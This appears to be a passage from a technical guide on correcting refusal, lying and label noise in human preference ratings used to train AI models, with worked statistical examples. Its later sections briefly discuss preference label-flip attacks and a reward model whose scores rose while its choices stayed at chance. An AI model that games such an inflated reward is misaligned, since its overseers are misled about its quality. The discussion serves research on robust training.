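*Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) used the kind of reasoning in the second row to study HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless record-keeping or because people had moved. This reasoning can exclude the true value if it rests on a false assumption. In the monitoring example, a collector that blamed a site fault would rule out the true figure of 70%, because there was no such fault.

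The third row is often the most useful, because interviews may show that only A feels risky. In that case, A is ahead whatever the exact figure. Without that assumption, A is ahead if at least 43% of refusers prefer it.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls the temptation to replace such ranges with a single figure "the lure of incredible certitude". Scientists and the public both reward definite findings, which gives researchers a reason to make stronger assumptions than they can defend.

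### When weighting works

Many pollsters deal with missing answers by weighting. If a group makes up 60% of the population but gives only 43% of the answers, they count each of its answers more heavily. This works if, within each group, the people who answered resemble those who refused.

Suppose 600 of the raters are employees, 80% of whom prefer A, and 400 are self-employed, 55% of whom prefer A. The table compares two patterns of refusal.

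| | Half of employees refuse, whatever their view | Half of A's supporters refuse in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' answers | 240 A, 60 B | 240 A, 120 B |
| Self-employed raters' answers | 220 A, 180 B | 110 A, 180 B |
| A's unweighted share | 65.7% | 53.8% |
| A's weighted share | 70% | 55.2% |

Weighting fully corrects the first pattern because refusal depends only on employment. It barely corrects the second, because the employees who answered don't represent all employees. Weighting by more detailed groups would help only if those groups captured whatever makes A's supporters refuse, and collecting more traits would make raters easier to recognise.

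*Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) compares conventional weighting with a method that allows refusal to depend on what the person would have answered. In a 2019 American survey, the weighted estimate of Trump support in the Midwest was ten points lower than the estimate from the other method.

### Encouraging and following up refusers

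Bailey's method encourages a randomly chosen group of people to answer, for example by offering them money. (The "randomized response" in the title does not mean randomly swapping answers.) A collector could send 1,000 raters an ordinary invitation and another 1,000 an invitation followed by reminders.

| | Ordinary invitation | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| A's supporters who answer | 140 of 700 | 280 of 700 |
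| B's supporters who answer | 180 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| A's share of the answers | 43.8% | 53.8% |

The collector sees only the number of answers for A and B in each group. But it assigned the reminders at random, so both groups should have about the same preferences. The ten-point rise therefore suggests that reluctant raters are more likely to prefer A.

To get a single estimate, the collector has to assume that reminders multiply the odds of answering by the same factor for A's supporters and B's. Under that assumption, only a true share of 70% fits all four counts. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about eight percentage points.

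If the encouragement works on only one side, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, if it doubles the answers for A from 140 to 280 and leaves those for B at 180, the method would estimate A's share at 82%, even if raters were split 50–50. A stronger promise of privacy is therefore a poor encouragement, because it is likely to affect frightened raters more than others. Ordinary reminders are safer. In a survey of researchers reported in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), payments and reminders together raised the completion rate from about 1.9% to 4.5%, mostly because of the reminders.

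A complete log of requests and replies can also help correct for missing ratings. Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024) used such a log in *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* to estimate an 18-point gender gap in students' plans to become entrepreneurs. They show that randomly varying the number of requests isn't enough if people's willingness to reply depends on when they are asked.

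People who reply late may resemble refusers only slightly more than people who reply at once do. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*, studied a postal survey about voting in the 2020 US election. Among people who replied to the first mailing, 87.9% said they had voted, compared with 81.9% of those who replied only after a second. Official turnout implies that only 42.4% of those who never replied had voted. A collector that assumed they voted at the same rate as late repliers would have overestimated their turnout by almost 40 percentage points.

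Li and colleagues produced an estimate of turnout close to the official figure by assuming that voting had the same effect on people's willingness to reply to each of the first two mailings. They acknowledge that the survey data can't test this assumption.

A simpler method is to ask a random sample of refusers again, with better protection. Suppose a custodian approaches 100 of the 350 people who refused the monitoring question. Eighty answer, and all choose A. If they are honest, between 80% and 100% of refusers prefer A, which narrows the range for the whole group from 35–70% to 63–70%. Choosing a different 100 people could move the lower figure by about three points. Raters must still be free to refuse, and repeated requests could make them more suspicious.

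The collector should focus on correcting for refusal in the questions where it biases the results most. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) found that these corrections were substantial for a few attitude questions and negligible for most.

### How much lying would reverse the result

Let θ be the share of raters who truly prefer A. A fraction f of A's supporters report B, and a fraction g of B's supporters report A. Then

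reported share for A = θ(1 − f) + (1 − θ)g

Rearranging gives

θ = (reported share − g) / (1 − f − g)

As in the first example, the reported share alone doesn't reveal the true one. All of these combinations give 42%:

| A's supporters who report B (f) | B's supporters who report A (g) | True share for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 42% |
| 16% | 0% | 50% |
| 40% | 0% | 70% |
| 50% | 10% | 80% |
| 10% | 30% | 20% |

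Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because each one adds another unknown true share and the rate of lying may change with the subject. Repeating a question doesn't help either if liars give the same false answer each time.

But the collector can calculate how much lying it would take to change the winner. As long as f and g add up to less than 100%, A is truly ahead whenever f exceeds g by more than 16 percentage points. The collector can then use its interviews and pilot to judge whether that much lying is plausible.

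An analyst can also assume a maximum rate of lying. If at most 20% of each side's supporters lie, A's true share is between 27.5% and 52.5%. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) used a limit of this kind, while also allowing for missing data, to bound poverty rates in ten European countries. In the monitoring example with 350 refusals, the upper limit for A rises from 70% to 78.8% if up to 20% of A's supporters who answered lied and none of B's did.

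A protected comparison group provides the missing information, if its members are honest. In the earlier pilot example, A gets 66% under the university's name and 42% under the company's. If everyone in the university group is honest and none of B's supporters lie to the company, about 36% of A's supporters lie to the company (1 − 0.42/0.66). With 1,000 raters in each group, the margin of error on that estimate is about five points.

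If some of A's supporters are also nervous about the university, its 66% is still a minimum for A's true support, as long as nobody lies in A's favour. But even if everyone answers the university honestly, we can't tell from the figures what share of each side's supporters lied to the company. The same figures would result if 50% of A's supporters and 26% of B's lied.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

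In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to combine judgements from people with different error rates, such as several doctors assessing the same patients. Their model assumes that each item has one correct answer and that each person has fixed chances of mistaking one answer for another. As with the chatbot users, expectation-maximization can estimate the error rates and the correct answers together, starting from the majority answers.

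Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and chooses A, while two others are right 60% of the time and choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are 0.9/0.1 × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1. The model therefore gives A a probability of 80%, even though most of the raters chose B.

This calculation assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. When most raters give the safe answer out of fear, the model treats their agreement as evidence that they are reliable. It may then estimate that an honest critic is right only 10% of the time and count each of that critic's votes for A as 9-to-1 evidence for B.

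Comparisons often have no correct answer, so researchers have added reliability to the Bradley-Terry model instead. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a version that multiplies the score gap by a number, β (beta), for each rater:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s_A − s_B)))

With a gap of 0.85, a rater with β = 1 chooses A 70% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 does so 60% of the time. A rater with β = 0 is guessing. A single β can't describe a rater who is honest about tides but guarded about employers. Liu, Shi and Sun describe newer models in which β varies with the type of question. But if nearly everyone is guarded about employers, these models still have no honest majority to learn from.

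### Training on labels that may be false

Other methods change how a model learns from doubtful labels. *PORT* (2026) sorts these methods into three groups: those that soften every label, those that filter out suspicious comparisons, and those that give such comparisons less weight.

If the collector knows the rate of random errors, r, it can remove their average effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for direct preference optimization (DPO):

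corrected loss = [(1 − r) × loss for the reported choice − r × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2r)

When 10% of the labels are false (r = 10%), training multiplies the loss for the reported choice by 1.125 and subtracts 0.125 times the loss for the opposite choice. Like the correction for randomized response, the formula fails when half the labels are false.

This correction can make the results worse when all the errors go in one direction. In both rows of the next table, 280 of 1,000 labels are false, and the collector correctly sets r to 28%.

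| Type of error | A's reported share | A's share after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors on both sides | 58.8% | 70% |
| 280 of A's supporters report B | 42% | 31.8% |

In the second row, the correction moves A further from the true 70%. In the simplified two-answer model, the chance that the trained model gives A would fall from 22% to less than 5%. A better formula would use f and g as separate error rates for the risky answer and the safe one. But the collector would need a protected group to estimate f and g, and would have to know which answer is the safe one in each comparison.

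Filtering and relabelling have a similar weakness. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) describes a method that decides during training whether each label is correct, reversed or too close to call. It starts with ordinary DPO, then measures how strongly the partly trained model favours each answer. If the model clearly favours the answer that the label rejected, the method trains partly on the reversed label. Averaged over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it beat ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. But if most raters have given the safe answer, the partly trained model will favour it too, and the method could reverse the honest votes for A.

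Most experiments don't test this danger. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which swaps a fixed share of labels chosen uniformly at random. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reversed between 10% and 40% of comparisons between pictures of digits, where the correct choice was the higher digit. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) reversed up to 40% of preference labels. This made ordinary DPO perform much worse, and a method that also used a separate reward model performed best at every error rate. That method would fail if the separate model had been trained on ratings from equally frightened raters.

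Reward models can learn even when many labels contain random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with half its labels replaced at random scored 0.757 on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 0.532 when all the labels were random. A constant shift in the ratings did little harm. But a constant shift affects every rating equally, whereas fearful raters favour answers with particular content.

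It also matters which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped the 30% of labels where the two answers' scores were furthest apart, the smaller reward model reversed 23% of its preferences. Swapping the 30% where the scores were closest reversed 40%, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random. In another test, reward models chose the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. The model trained with half its labels swapped chose no better than chance, but the scores it gave its chosen answers rose as it had more answers to choose from. A collector who watched only those scores would have thought the model was improving.

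Researchers have begun to study deliberate errors separately from random ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier methods for fixed datasets mostly dealt with random noise, and proposes a defence against an attacker who can reverse a limited number of labels. A collector would still need a credible upper limit on how many of its raters lie.

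### Scoring a dataset's reliability

*Data Reliability Scoring* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examines how to tell which of several datasets is closest to the truth when nobody knows the truth. The method needs another observation that is related to people's true answers but not affected by the answers they report.

Suppose 80% of A's supporters and 40% of B's say they would rather work from home, a question that frightens nobody. If everyone is honest about monitoring, the answers look like this:

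| | Reports A | Reports B |
|---|---|---|
| Would rather work from home | 56% | 12% |
| Would rather not | 14% | 18% |

The Gram determinant score multiplies the two diagonal pairs, subtracts one product from the other and squares the result. Here it is (0.56 × 0.18 − 0.12 × 0.14)², or about 0.0071. If 40% of A's supporters report B instead, the two columns become more alike and the score falls to about 0.0025. The score can therefore reveal a problem even when every liar gives the same safe answer.

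The score doesn't show what kind of problem the data has. If 40% of raters in both camps had clicked at random, the score would also have been about 0.0025. It can be used to compare datasets about the same true answers, such as those from two randomly assigned groups in a pilot, but it has no fixed pass mark. Chen and colleagues also prove that no score of this kind can always rank datasets by their number of false labels, even when most labels are correct.

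In simulations with six kinds of false reporting, the score fell as more labels became false. The researchers also scored US employment figures against tax deposits. The first published figures scored 3.5 million, those revised a month later 24.9 million, and the final ones 33.9 million. The researchers caution that officials may have used tax records when revising the figures, which would break the method's assumption. The same problem would arise if frightened raters changed their answers about working from home as well as their ratings.

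### What to disclose with the data

Anyone who reuses a set of ratings needs enough information to repeat this analysis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often lack reliable rater codes and usually omit workload, earlier tasks and how the collector assigned the work. The documentation should cover at least the following points, giving totals instead of individual records where those records could identify someone.

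| What to disclose | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Invitations, answers and each type of refusal, by question | Calculate limits for the missing answers |
| What raters were told about the purpose, and who could see their answers | Judge which answers might have felt risky |
| Pay, care checks, suspensions and grounds for rejecting work | See whether raters had a reason to give the expected answer |
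| The chance of a random swap, and whether the file contains raw or corrected labels | Avoid correcting the labels twice, or not at all |
| The number of raters, ratings per rater, vendors and teams | Calculate a realistic margin of error |
| Results from protected groups, including unfavourable ones | Estimate how much falsification there was |
| Each filter, weight and assumption, with results before and after | See which decisions changed the conclusion |

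Processing can introduce errors too, so the collector should keep an untouched copy of what it received, under the same protections and deletion dates as the other ratings. Wu cites UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset with a bug in its scoring. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, but people found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.
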